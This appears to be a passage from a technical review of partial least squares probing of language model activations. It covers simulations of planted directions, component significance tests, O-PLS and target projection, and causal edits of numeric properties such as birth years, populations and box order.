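Heptane is one substance with one spectrum, but PLS needed all five components to predict it well, probably because the spectra of the other four chemicals overlap with heptane's and the probe has to cancel them. The fifth component accounts for a quarter of the variance in heptane but almost none of the variance in the spectra. The number of components depends more on the rest of the mixture than on heptane, so it would be a mistake to interpret them as five aspects of heptane.

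### Planted directions that PLS does not recover

If later components corresponded to separate features, PLS should find those features in simulations where the researchers know what they are. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki took 300-coordinate vectors for 4,000 words and built a label from three chosen directions, weighted 1, 0.7 and 0.5, plus noise. Ten components brought the PLS coefficients to a similarity of at least 0.98 with the least-squares coefficients, so the later components were useful.

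They then compared the space that PLS found with the space of the three planted directions. They paired up directions from the two spaces as closely as possible and took the cosine of each pair, called a principal cosine. A perfect match would give a cosine of 1, but the average was only 0.28 to 0.35, depending on the strength of the signal. With the strongest signal, one pair had a cosine of 0.91 and the other two had cosines of about 0.1 or less. Uncorrelated random data gave nearly the same result.

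More data or less noise would barely change this result. The label is a weighted sum of scores along three directions, which equals a score along one combined direction. Infinitely many other sets of three directions would produce exactly the same label, so no method could recover the original three from it.

Another simulation concerned suppressors, which are variables that improve a prediction by cancelling interference, as coordinate b does in the four statements. The label was the score along a main direction minus the score along a suppressor direction. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki fitted two components and rotated them with varimax, a standard method for making components easier to interpret. The second rotated component had little alignment with the suppressor, with an average cosine between 0.04 and 0.29 across eight settings. But its scores correlated with the label at 0.19 to 0.35,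 and it passed their significance test in 80% to 100% of runs. The results were similar when the two planted directions were perpendicular and there was no interference to suppress. A significant second component therefore doesn't even show that the label involves a suppressor.

They also tested interactions, where the effect of one concept on the label depends on another. When they planted an interaction, the second component had a cosine of 0.05 with the direction that modified the effect, no higher than a random direction would have. PLS picked up the interaction only after they multiplied the two sets of scores and added the product as an extra column. The first component then had a cosine of 0.79 with that column.

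### What a significant component certifies

To test a later component, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki subtract what the earlier components explain from both the activations and the label, then treat the remainder as a new data set with one component. They then run the split-half test described earlier, usually with J = 50 random splits. Its approximate version uses the formula

t = z̄ / (s√(1/J + n₂/n₁))

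where z̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation, across splits, of the transformed correlations between predictions and held-out labels, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and test halves. The term n₂/n₁ corrects for the overlap between splits and makes t about seven times smaller. The researcher tests the components in order and stops at the first that fails. To detect the same signal, this test needed a median of 22% fewer examples than a permutation test on cross-validated scores, which is a real advantage when labels are scarce.

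The rule requires at least 25 examples because the transformed correlations are not close enough to normal with fewer. It also requires a stable rank of at least 3, because below that the first principal component carries more than a third of the variance of the standardised columns. If one direction dominates completely, PLS finds it on every training half, with one sign or the other. All 50 correlations then depend on the label's correlation with that direction, and t no longer follows the distribution that the test assumes. In 25 settings without any signal, the rule caught every case where the false-alarm rate at the 5% or 10% level was too high, and missed only a few where it was too low.

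A layer where one or two principal components account for most of the variance may well fail this rule, unless standardising the coordinates spreads the variance out. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's closest test to probing a deep network used word vectors made by averaging the outputs of XLM-R, a multilingual language model, over up to 20 sentences per word. Planted signals were about as easy to detect in these vectors as in ordinary word vectors.

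Their main example uses ratings of how pleasant 13,365 English words are. The third component passed the test with p ≈ 10⁻²⁴ and the fourth with p ≈ 10⁻¹¹, but the cross-validated R² rose only from 0.601 to 0.625 after the second component. With thousands of examples, the test can detect an improvement too small to matter in practice. The p-values shouldn't be taken literally, since Lenartowicz and Plisiecki found the test reliable only at the 5% and 10% levels and advise against using it at 1%.

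A simpler version of the test gives stronger support for the same conclusion. It fits all the components on one half of the data and tests them on the other half, using a single split chosen in advance. For jointly normal data, the chance of keeping any component that adds nothing to the earlier ones is provably at most 5%. The word ratings are not normal, but a permutation version of the test requires only that the examples be independent. All five components tested passed both versions. Their scores had correlations of 0.741, 0.341, 0.205, 0.108 and 0.057 with what the earlier components left unexplained, so the fourth component explained about 1% of the remaining variance.

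Passing this test is evidence that adding some positive multiple of the component would reduce the error on new data. A component can do this just by correcting earlier components, without representing a separate feature. With enough statements like those in the four-statement example, the second component would pass easily because it raises R² from 0.2 to 1, even though the label encodes only whether a statement is true.

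### The best K is not the dimension of a concept

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki also built a label from a single direction, which accounted for 70% of the label's variance, and chose K by cross-validation. The usual choice was 6 on word vectors and 2 on uncorrelated random data of the same size. Even the second component on the random data appeared only because independent coordinates correlate slightly in any sample. The concept had one dimension in both cases, and the difference in K came from the correlations between coordinates.

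Researchers who use PLS on biological samples know this pattern. According to *Piecewise multivariate modelling of sequential metabolic profiling data*, the best number of components normally exceeds the number of independent outcomes when the measurements contain systematic variation unrelated to those outcomes. Activations contain much of this variation because a text has many properties besides the one a researcher has labelled.

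K can also be lower than the number of dimensions a network uses to represent a concept. Suppose a network spreads a concept over ten directions with equal variance, and the label is the sum of the ten scores. PLS then needs only one component, because the sum lies along one combined direction. Cho and colleagues found that AUC peaked at 2 to 8 components in eleven language models. This shows how many corrections were worth fitting with the labels they had, but the models could represent correctness in fewer or more dimensions.

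Using several labels would be more informative than adding components for one label. If a researcher labels the same answers for factual accuracy, plausibility and the model's own judgement, each label has its own vector of covariances with the activations. Clear differences between the three vectors would be evidence of more than one direction, and a single label cannot provide that evidence.

### Rotated, filtered and sparse components

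Several methods are meant to make components easier to interpret. Varimax rotates the components within the space they span so that each item loads strongly on a few axes and weakly on the rest. In Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's analysis, the items are words, and one interprets an axis by looking at the words at its two ends. The main axis for pleasantness in English runs from words like "elegant" and "lovely" to words like "injuries" and "damage".

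Rotation makes the axes easier to read without making prediction worse, but the rotated scores are generally correlated, so the axes no longer have separate shares of R² that add up. A rotated axis also has no significance test of its own. The result depends on which words one rotates towards, and Lenartowicz and Plisiecki recommend fixing that choice in advance. Activation coordinates have no readable names, so simple loadings on them may mean little. In the four-statement example, varimax on the coordinates would leave (1, 0) and (0, −1) as they are, because each already loads on a single coordinate, and would miss (1, −1), which reads out truth.

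Orthogonal PLS (O-PLS), which Trygg and Wold (2002) proposed in *Orthogonal projections to latent structures (O-PLS)*, simplifies the model by removing variation in the measurements that is uncorrelated with the label. For a single label, only one predictive component is left. On the four statements, the first loading vector is (1, 0.8), and the part of it perpendicular to the first weight vector is (0, 0.8). Scores along that direction are proportional to b, which has no covariance with truth. Subtracting what b explains from each coordinate leaves a − b = y in the first and b − b = 0 in the second, so only truth remains, along its encoding direction (1, 0).

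However, O-PLS does not improve the predictions. Boulet and Sabatier (2020) note in *Further investigations on the relationship between the OPLS preprocessing and the NAS* that O-PLS followed by PLS gives exactly the same predictions as PLS alone. Kemsley and Tapp show how to get the filtered data from an ordinary PLS model with one extra calculation. Ergon (2014) found in *Comparison of simple projection methods (OPLS, PLSO, and TP)* that the single predictive score is the probe's usual prediction on a different scale. O-PLS does let a researcher present the probe honestly, as one readout for one label with the corrections shown separately.

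The filtered data can also mislead. On four sets of spectra, Boulet and Sabatier found that after O-PLS had removed enough dimensions, the remaining spectra all had nearly the same shape, and a regression on a single wavelength predicted about as well as one on all the wavelengths. Likewise, a researcher might find that one coordinate of the filtered activations predicts truth and think she had found a truth neuron, when the filter had made nearly every coordinate proportional to the probe's prediction.

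Wise and Shaver conclude that the O-PLS component is closer to a substance's true spectrum than the ordinary PLS coefficients are, but depends strongly on how the concentrations of the different substances correlate. It was also more sensitive to chance correlations than the coefficients were, even with 2,000 samples.

Target projection gives a similar result in fewer steps. It scales the PLS coefficients to length 1 to get a direction w, computes the scores t = Xw, and regresses every coordinate on these scores to get the loadings p = X′t/t′t. *Majority scoring with backward elimination in PLS for high dimensional spectrum data* gives these formulas. Kvalheim (2020) uses the projection to rank variables by importance, and the software described in *Multivariate pattern analysis* performs it automatically after PLS.

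Since p is proportional to X′Xw, target projection is Haufe and colleagues' conversion from readout to pattern. A researcher who fits enough components to match least squares and then applies target projection therefore gets the difference of means again, including any correlated concepts it contains. Indahl (2017) examines O-PLS and target projection in *The O-PLS methodology for orthogonal signal correction* and finds fundamental misconceptions in the case for such filters.

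Sparse PLS sets most of the weights in each component to zero. For the pleasantness ratings, three components using 100 of the 300 coordinates each gave a combined R² of 0.621 on the data used for fitting, compared with 0.631 when they used all 300. Five components with 50 coordinates each reached 0.634. Some of those five are easy to interpret, such as the second, which contrasts "easygoing" and "affectionate" with "industrial" and "carbon". The fourth has "madden", "shovel", "sequel" and "donkey" at one end, with no obvious connection between them.

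Sparse PLS favours directions close to the coordinate axes, so rotating the activation space changes its predictions, which doesn't happen with ordinary PLS on unscaled columns. This is an advantage only if individual coordinates mean something. It would make more sense to apply sparse PLS to the features of a sparse autoencoder, because each column would then have at least a candidate description. But those features can also be correlated, so the later components would still contain corrections.

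The autoencoder's dictionary of features can also be used to check ordinary PLS. If a later component is a feature, it should closely match one dictionary entry, whereas a correction is more likely to be a mixture of several. Some resemblance will occur by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction's closest match among 65,536 other random directions has a cosine of about 0.07. Real dictionaries are not random and PLS is biased towards high-variance directions, so a better baseline is the best match for components fitted to shuffled labels. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki mention autoencoder directions as a possible use for their test but did not try it.

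### When the same component keeps turning up

There is still a reasonable case for naming later components. Although the axes may come from the algorithm, they are not arbitrary, since the second component is a definite direction for a given population of texts. If that direction recurs in new samples and in other models, and always separates the same kinds of text, it seems fair to name it.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki themselves provide the best evidence for this reply. They fitted three components to ratings of pleasantness and arousal in English, Polish and Spanish, and of dominance in English and Polish, using word vectors trained on separate collections of text. In all eight cases, at least one later axis contrasted technical or descriptive words with emotional ones after rotation. For pleasantness in English, "industrial", "containing" and "storage" were at one end and "blessings", "faithful"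 and "compassion" at the other. When they replaced the English vectors with random numbers, the word lists were incoherent and none of 60 fits was significant, so the method does not produce such contrasts from random vectors. The leading principal components, which ignore the ratings, did not reproduce the axis either.

Yet they interpret this axis as a correction. In their account, the main axis predicts values that are too high for emotionally charged words and too low for technical ones, and the later axis offsets these errors. A correction can recur as reliably as a feature, because the same interference requires the same correction. New samples of statements like the four in the example would give the same second component.

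The contrast also recurs only loosely. It is on the second axis in some fits and on the third in others, and Lenartowicz and Plisiecki identify it by reading lists of words, without a measure of similarity. For pleasantness in Spanish, one end of the third axis has "pipe", "rock" and "leaves", while the other has "support", "consolidate" and "promote", which have little emotional content. With the XLM-R vectors, the later axes instead showed a cluster of food and sensory words and a contrast between abstract evaluations and concrete nouns.

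A more telling test is to change the interference but not the network. If topic varied half as much between the four statements, the second score would be 0.5a − b instead of 0.8a − b. If all the statements had the same topic, there would be no second component, even though the network would still store truth and topic in the same way. A researcher can run this test on real texts by refitting PLS on a narrower or differently balanced set. A component that changes or disappears was probably a correction, while one that stays the same is a better candidate for a feature.

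Fitting a different label to the same texts also helps distinguish features from corrections, because a feature of the network could reappear with the new label, while a correction is specific to the label whose errors it repairs. In English and Polish, the third axes for different ratings mostly shared none of the top 20 words at either end, which is consistent with corrections. However, some axes did share words at one end: 8 of 20 for pleasantness and dominance in English, where the two ratings are themselves correlated, and 16 of 20 for pleasantness and arousal in Spanish. The later axes from XLM-R recurred across all three ratings, so they look more like general structure in the vectors than corrections for one rating.

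The proposed name needs its own test. If a component seems to represent technical language, the researcher can label new texts for that property and check whether the component's scores predict it among texts with the same value of the original label. Components from different models can't be compared coordinate by coordinate, because coordinate 17 in one network has no relation to coordinate 17 in another. The researcher can instead run the same texts through both networks and correlate the components' scores. It would be reasonable to name a direction that passed all these checks, but to count it as a feature, the researcher would also need to show that changing it affects the model's output predictably.

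## Whether the model uses the directions: interventions on numeric properties

Numeric properties are useful for testing whether the model uses a direction because they allow a graded prediction. If a direction encodes a person's birth year and the model relies on it, shifting the activations along that direction should make the model give a later year, and larger shifts should change the year more.

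### The edit and its controls

The researcher replaces the activation x at a chosen layer and token with

x + αu

where u is a PLS direction of length 1 and α is the step size. The remaining layers then run as usual, and she records the model's answer for a range of positive and negative α.

A changed answer is weak evidence by itself that the model uses a direction, because a large enough edit in any direction disrupts a network. Researchers therefore repeat the edit with random directions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers a model from one language to another, scales its random vectors to the same length as the real edit.

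Random directions are a weak control for PLS directions. Suppose the later layers respond only to the 50 directions, out of 4,096, along which the activations vary most. A random vector has about 11% of its length in the space spanned by those 50, whereas a PLS direction may lie almost entirely within it, because PLS favours high variance. An intervention of the same size along the PLS direction would then change the activations in that space about nine times as much, whatever property the direction was fitted to. PLS directions fitted to shuffled labels would be a stricter control, because they also tend to lie along high-variance directions.

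A direction that passes this test may still not be specific to birth years. To check, the researcher applies the birth-year edit while asking the model about something else, such as a town's elevation. If that answer also rises steadily, the direction probably encodes something more general, such as "a larger number".

### Birth years in Llama 2

Heinzerling and Inui started this line of work. For each of six properties (birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude), they took 1,000 well-known people or places from the database Wikidata and asked the model questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way up the network, and fitted PLS to predict the number the model gave in reply. This is the right label for a study of what drives the model's answers.

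Seven PLS components of Llama 2 13B's activations, which have 5,120 coordinates, predicted people's birth years with an R² of 0.91. For the other properties, R² was between 0.79 and 0.84, except for elevation, at only 0.43. With shuffled labels or random activations, PLS found nothing predictive. Across four models, the best fits used 2 to 17 components, compared with 50 to 100 for regression on principal components. Heinzerling and Inui take this as a tighter upper limit on how complex the representation is. But PLS needs fewer components partly because it uses the labels to choose them, and the number it needs is not the dimension of a concept.

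The experiments used 100 new people or places per property and 80 step sizes, which covered the range of projections in the training data. Each edit changed five neighbouring layers and up to four neighbouring tokens, because later layers can partly undo a change made in one place (self-repair). The measure of success was Spearman's rank correlation between the step size and the number in the answer. It depends only on the order of the values, and is 1 if the two always rise together.

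The table shows some of the answers for Popper, who was born in 1902. Heinzerling and Inui scaled the steps so that the largest is 1.

| Direction | Step −1 | Step −0.5 | No edit | Step 0.5 | Step 1 | Rank correlation, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 1815 | 1619 | 1902 | 1932 | 1941 | 0.91 |
| Component 5 | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1964 | 2012 | 0.98 |

Component 5 moves the answer most steadily, but a different component covaries most with the label. This fits the earlier point that the algorithm determines the order of components. Component 5 had the highest correlation of six components on one person, so it needs testing on other people before we conclude much about it.

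Edits can also produce strange answers despite a high rank correlation. With component 5, steps from −0.1 down to −1 moved the year only from 1882 to 1880. Editing the population of Zittau, a German town, gave a correlation of 0.98 as well. The unedited answer was 40,000, the smallest upward step raised it to 10 million, and larger steps raised it to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. The direction clearly influences the answer, but the population does not change in proportion to the size of the step. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model jumps between numbers that are common in its training data.

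The rank correlation for Llama 2 13B averaged 0.85 across properties, with a spread of only ±0.07. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's values of 0.55 for longitude and 0.65 for population. A more important problem is that Heinzerling and Inui used shuffled-label controls only for prediction. They did not repeat the edits with random or shuffled-label directions, so we don't know what correlation an arbitrary direction would have produced.

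### Side effects on other properties

They tested for side effects by applying each property's edits while asking the model about the other properties. In Llama 2 13B, the average correlation was 0.58 for the other properties and 0.85 for the intended one. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the figures were 0.53 and 0.65, so an edit affected other properties almost as consistently as the intended one.

Some spillover is reasonable because some properties are related. People born later also die later, so a model that gives Popper a later birth year arguably should give him a later year of death, and the correlation for that pair was 0.68. But such relationships can't explain an average of 0.58 over all pairs. Heinzerling and Inui think that the smaller model may encode a general scale from small to large, which it converts into years or metres depending on the question, and that the larger model adds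 directions specific to each property.

*大規模言語モデルにおいて数値属性間で共有されるスケーリングベクトルの解析とその応用* (Minegishi, Takagi and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea of a general scale. The researchers looked for "scaling vectors" shared between nine numeric properties in Llama 3.1 8B. When they fitted PLS to eight properties and tested it on the ninth, it ranked birth years, death years and areas quite well. When they edited activations, the side effects were larger for pairs of properties where PLS fitted to one could predict the other. The few-label tests described earlier would not reveal that a probe had found a general scale instead of a direction specific to birth year, because a probe for a general scale can also predict birth years well on new people.

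Part of the spillover may come from the vector that researchers add. Minegishi and colleagues added a component's loadings, not its weights. In the four-statement example, adding the first weight vector changes only truth, but adding the first loading vector, (1, 0.8), raises truth by 0.2 and the topic by 0.4. Loadings describe everything that varies with a score, so adding them is likely to change other properties too. Heinzerling and Inui do not say which vector they added.

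*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, extended the work to four models with up to 70 billion parameters. PLS fitted to the year a person started working predicted birth years better than PLS fitted to birth years did. The two years have a rank correlation of 0.98 in Wikidata, so some confusion is unavoidable, but some of the correlations between probes were stronger than those between the real quantities. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for the start of work mostly tracked birth year once the researchers controlled for the overlap between the two, while the probe for birth year tracked its own property better.

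One remedy is to estimate the edit directions for several properties together. For a network that keeps a running count, *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) regresses the activations on the count and other known properties of the input, and uses the coefficients of the count as the edit. These coefficients describe how the activations change when the count rises by one and the other listed properties stay the same. The paper notes that the edit is still not guaranteed to change only the network's own count. Separating birth year from the start of work this way would take many examples if their linear correlation is also about 0.98, because such a correlation multiplies the variance of each coefficient by about 25.

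### From recalling a year to comparing two

A question such as "In what year was Popper born?" requires only recall. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models use the same kind of direction to compare two people or places, as in "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" The experiments tested Llama 3 8B on birth years, death years and latitudes, and Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on birth years. Five PLS components predicted each property with R² above 0.8.

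They then shifted the activation at the last token of the second name along the first PLS component and counted how often the answer flipped between yes and no. For birth and death years, the PLS direction flipped more answers than a random direction did. The gap was much smaller for latitude, but the latitude result is not very informative because Llama answered only 56% of those questions correctly even with the best prompt, and an edit in any direction can easily flip an answer that is close to a guess.

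The edits worked only in roughly the first half of the layers. In Mistral the effect peaked around layer 11 and disappeared around layer 16. One likely reason is that by then the model has already copied the information it needs from the name to the end of the prompt, so editing it at the name has little effect. If so, a PLS probe could still predict the year from the name's tokens in later layers, even though the answer no longer depends on the year stored there.

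The count of flips is a weaker test than it could be because it includes flips in both directions, while moving Messi's birth year later should change answers only from no to yes. Counting only those flips would make the test stronger, but a direction that simply makes the model more likely to output yes would still pass. Shifting the birth year of the first person named instead would detect such a direction, because a later year for Cristiano should change answers from yes to no.

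El-Shangiti and colleagues used a single step size, derived from the first component, and acknowledge that they did not explore how it affects the results. They also don't state whether the random vectors had the same length as the PLS edit. The difference between the effects of the PLS edit and the random vectors could be larger or smaller with another step size.

Later work confirms that the layer matters. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, used ridge regression instead of PLS to find a direction for the size of a number. In early layers, edits along this direction changed comparisons 4.1 times as much as edits along random directions did. In later layers, the ratio was only 1.2, although the distances between activations reflected the sizes of the numbers most clearly there. The ratio of 4.1 is some evidence that the model uses the direction, but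 a direction with high variance might produce the same ratio without being specific to size. The probe's R² could not identify the right layer because it was 1.0 in all of them, which was almost inevitable with 4,096 coordinates and 26 numbers.

El-Shangiti and colleagues concluded that models answer comparisons by first reading off each value and then comparing them. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m, and tried to predict each model's preference from features of the question.

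| Features used to predict the preference of Qwen3-4B | R², all questions | R², close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| True difference between the quantities | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Which numeral is larger, and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

In close comparisons, one quantity is at most about 1.6 times the other. True differences vary little among these comparisons, which partly explains the very low figures, but the two crude cues also did better across all questions. Editing the activations along directions for these cues shifted the answers as expected. The model therefore seems to combine rough rules of thumb instead of converting both quantities to metres and comparing them.

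Birth years have no units, so these results do not refute the two-step account, but they show that more than one mechanism could explain an effective edit. For example, if the model only had a rule that recent names belong to younger people, shifting a name towards "recent" would also flip comparisons. Heinzerling and Inui coauthored both comparison studies, so the more sceptical reading comes from the group that proposed the original one.

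### The order of objects in boxes

The edits in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) allow a more exact prediction. The model reads a list of seven boxes and their contents, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and must then complete "Box Z contains the". Dai and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes a box's place in this list.

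They found it with PCA and edited the activation of "Z" along the first principal component. One step made Llama 2 7B answer "stone", which belongs to the second box, and two steps made it answer "map". In each of the three examples they print, five of the six step sizes produced the intended object. A general disruption of the model would be very unlikely to move the answer through the list in order.

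They also showed that the direction tracks the order of the boxes rather than how far into the text each box appears. They put filler words in front of the list, which moved every box to a later position without changing the order. The scores along the direction correlated strongly with order and barely with position. The direction also ordered objects and boxes that the text mentioned without relating them, so it isn't specific to the link between a box and its contents.

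The paper uses PLS only for a check in the appendix, where the first PLS component and the first principal component each predicted the order of the boxes almost perfectly. The two methods agree here because the data set repeats one sentence pattern, so the order is probably the main thing that varies between the activations. Birth years are different, because most of the variation between people has nothing to do with when they were born. The box results are good evidence that a leading PLS component can coincide with a direction the model uses, but they don't show that it will on less controlled text.

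### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can change the model's answer by producing an activation that no text would produce. The effect would then show how the network reacts to an artificial input rather than how it normally works.

Heinzerling and Inui limited this risk by taking their step sizes from the range in the training data. This keeps a single shift within the normal range along one direction, but the resulting combination of properties may still be abnormal. For example, the model might never produce an activation that combines a birth year of 2012 with everything else it associates with Popper. Editing several layers adds to the risk because transformer layers add their outputs to a running total. If the same shift is added at five layers in a row, the combined shift may be as much as five times the intended size.

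*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of which numbers models tend to choose when any number would do, raises this objection about its own edits and checks them by taking the activation's value along the edited direction in one natural text and putting it into another. These swaps had little effect on average, though some individual effects were substantial, and replacing a larger part of the activation moved the model's choice further. If swaps for birth years also had much weaker effects than the usual edits, that would suggest the edits exaggerate how much the model normally relies on the direction.

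The right step size also depends on how the model spaces its numbers. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) recorded activations for numbers near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each gap between neighbouring groups would be ten times the last on a linear scale and equal to the last on a logarithmic one. In Llama 2 7B, each gap was 0.83 times the last along the first principal component and 2.6 times the last along the PLS direction. PLS used the raw numbers as labels, so the largest ones dominated the covariance and stretched that end of the scale. AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found linear effects because they looked at narrow ranges. That would explain why edits of birth years work better than edits of populations, since most birth years in the data lie within a few centuries, while populations range from thousands to millions. Using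 the logarithm of the population as the label would be a sensible precaution.

A further way to choose the step is to calculate it from the probe. If the probe predicts ŷ and the researcher wants it to predict y*, the smallest edit that achieves this is

Δx = β(y* − ŷ) / ‖β‖²

where β is the vector of coefficients. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, used a similar formula with regression on principal components. Their variable was how strongly a verb prefers "gave her a book" to "gave a book to her". They built vectors from example sentences for 22 verbs and added them to the activations of new sentences, which made the model favour one construction or the other. How strong this effect was depended on the preference of the verb in the examples. When they edited the vectors to reverse each verb's preference, the relationship between preference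 and effect reversed as well. When they set every verb to the same value, the differences between verbs almost disappeared.

This pattern is more convincing than a rising curve, because a general disruption would not produce both results. The same test would be easy to run on birth years, by giving everyone the same year and checking whether the model's answers converge on it. The formula shares a weakness with the probe it comes from. It moves the activation along the readout direction, which can change other properties too, as it did for the four statements.

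### Good detection without control

A direction that separates two classes perfectly can still fail to steer the model as intended. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented places. The difference of means, which is the first PLS component on unscaled activations, separated real places from invented ones with an AUC of 1.000. But adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

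A direction computed from the model's output weights, by contrasting words that typically begin a refusal with words that begin an answer, did increase refusals. It was nearly perpendicular to the difference of means, with a cosine of −0.06. Galeone and colleagues warn against using such a cosine to predict whether an edit will work. They also studied whether the model wraps its output in formatting marks. A direction from the output weights removed the marks in every case, while none of 100 random directions of the same length did. The edit was only 0.6% as long as the activation. This direction was also nearly perpendicular to one computed from examples with and without the marks.

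The failure is less surprising given that the labels recorded whether a place exists, while the experiment measured whether the model refuses to answer. A model may encode that a name is unfamiliar without having learned to refuse because of it. Heinzerling and Inui fitted PLS to the numbers the model gave, so their probe and their edits concerned the same thing, which may be one reason their edits worked. This match doesn't guarantee success, though. Zhou and colleagues found a second signal in their vectors, for how surprising a verb's construction was. They could decode and edit it, but the model did not use it when choosing between constructions.

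A model may use a direction even when editing it appears to have no effect. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) replaced the numerical value in a part of the activation that does not affect the digit the model is about to write. That digit barely changed, but the model's preference for the next digit reversed and the full answer changed. An experiment that scored only the first token would have missed this effect. An edit can also fail because the model stores the same information elsewhere or because later layers compensate for the change, so a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one with good controls.
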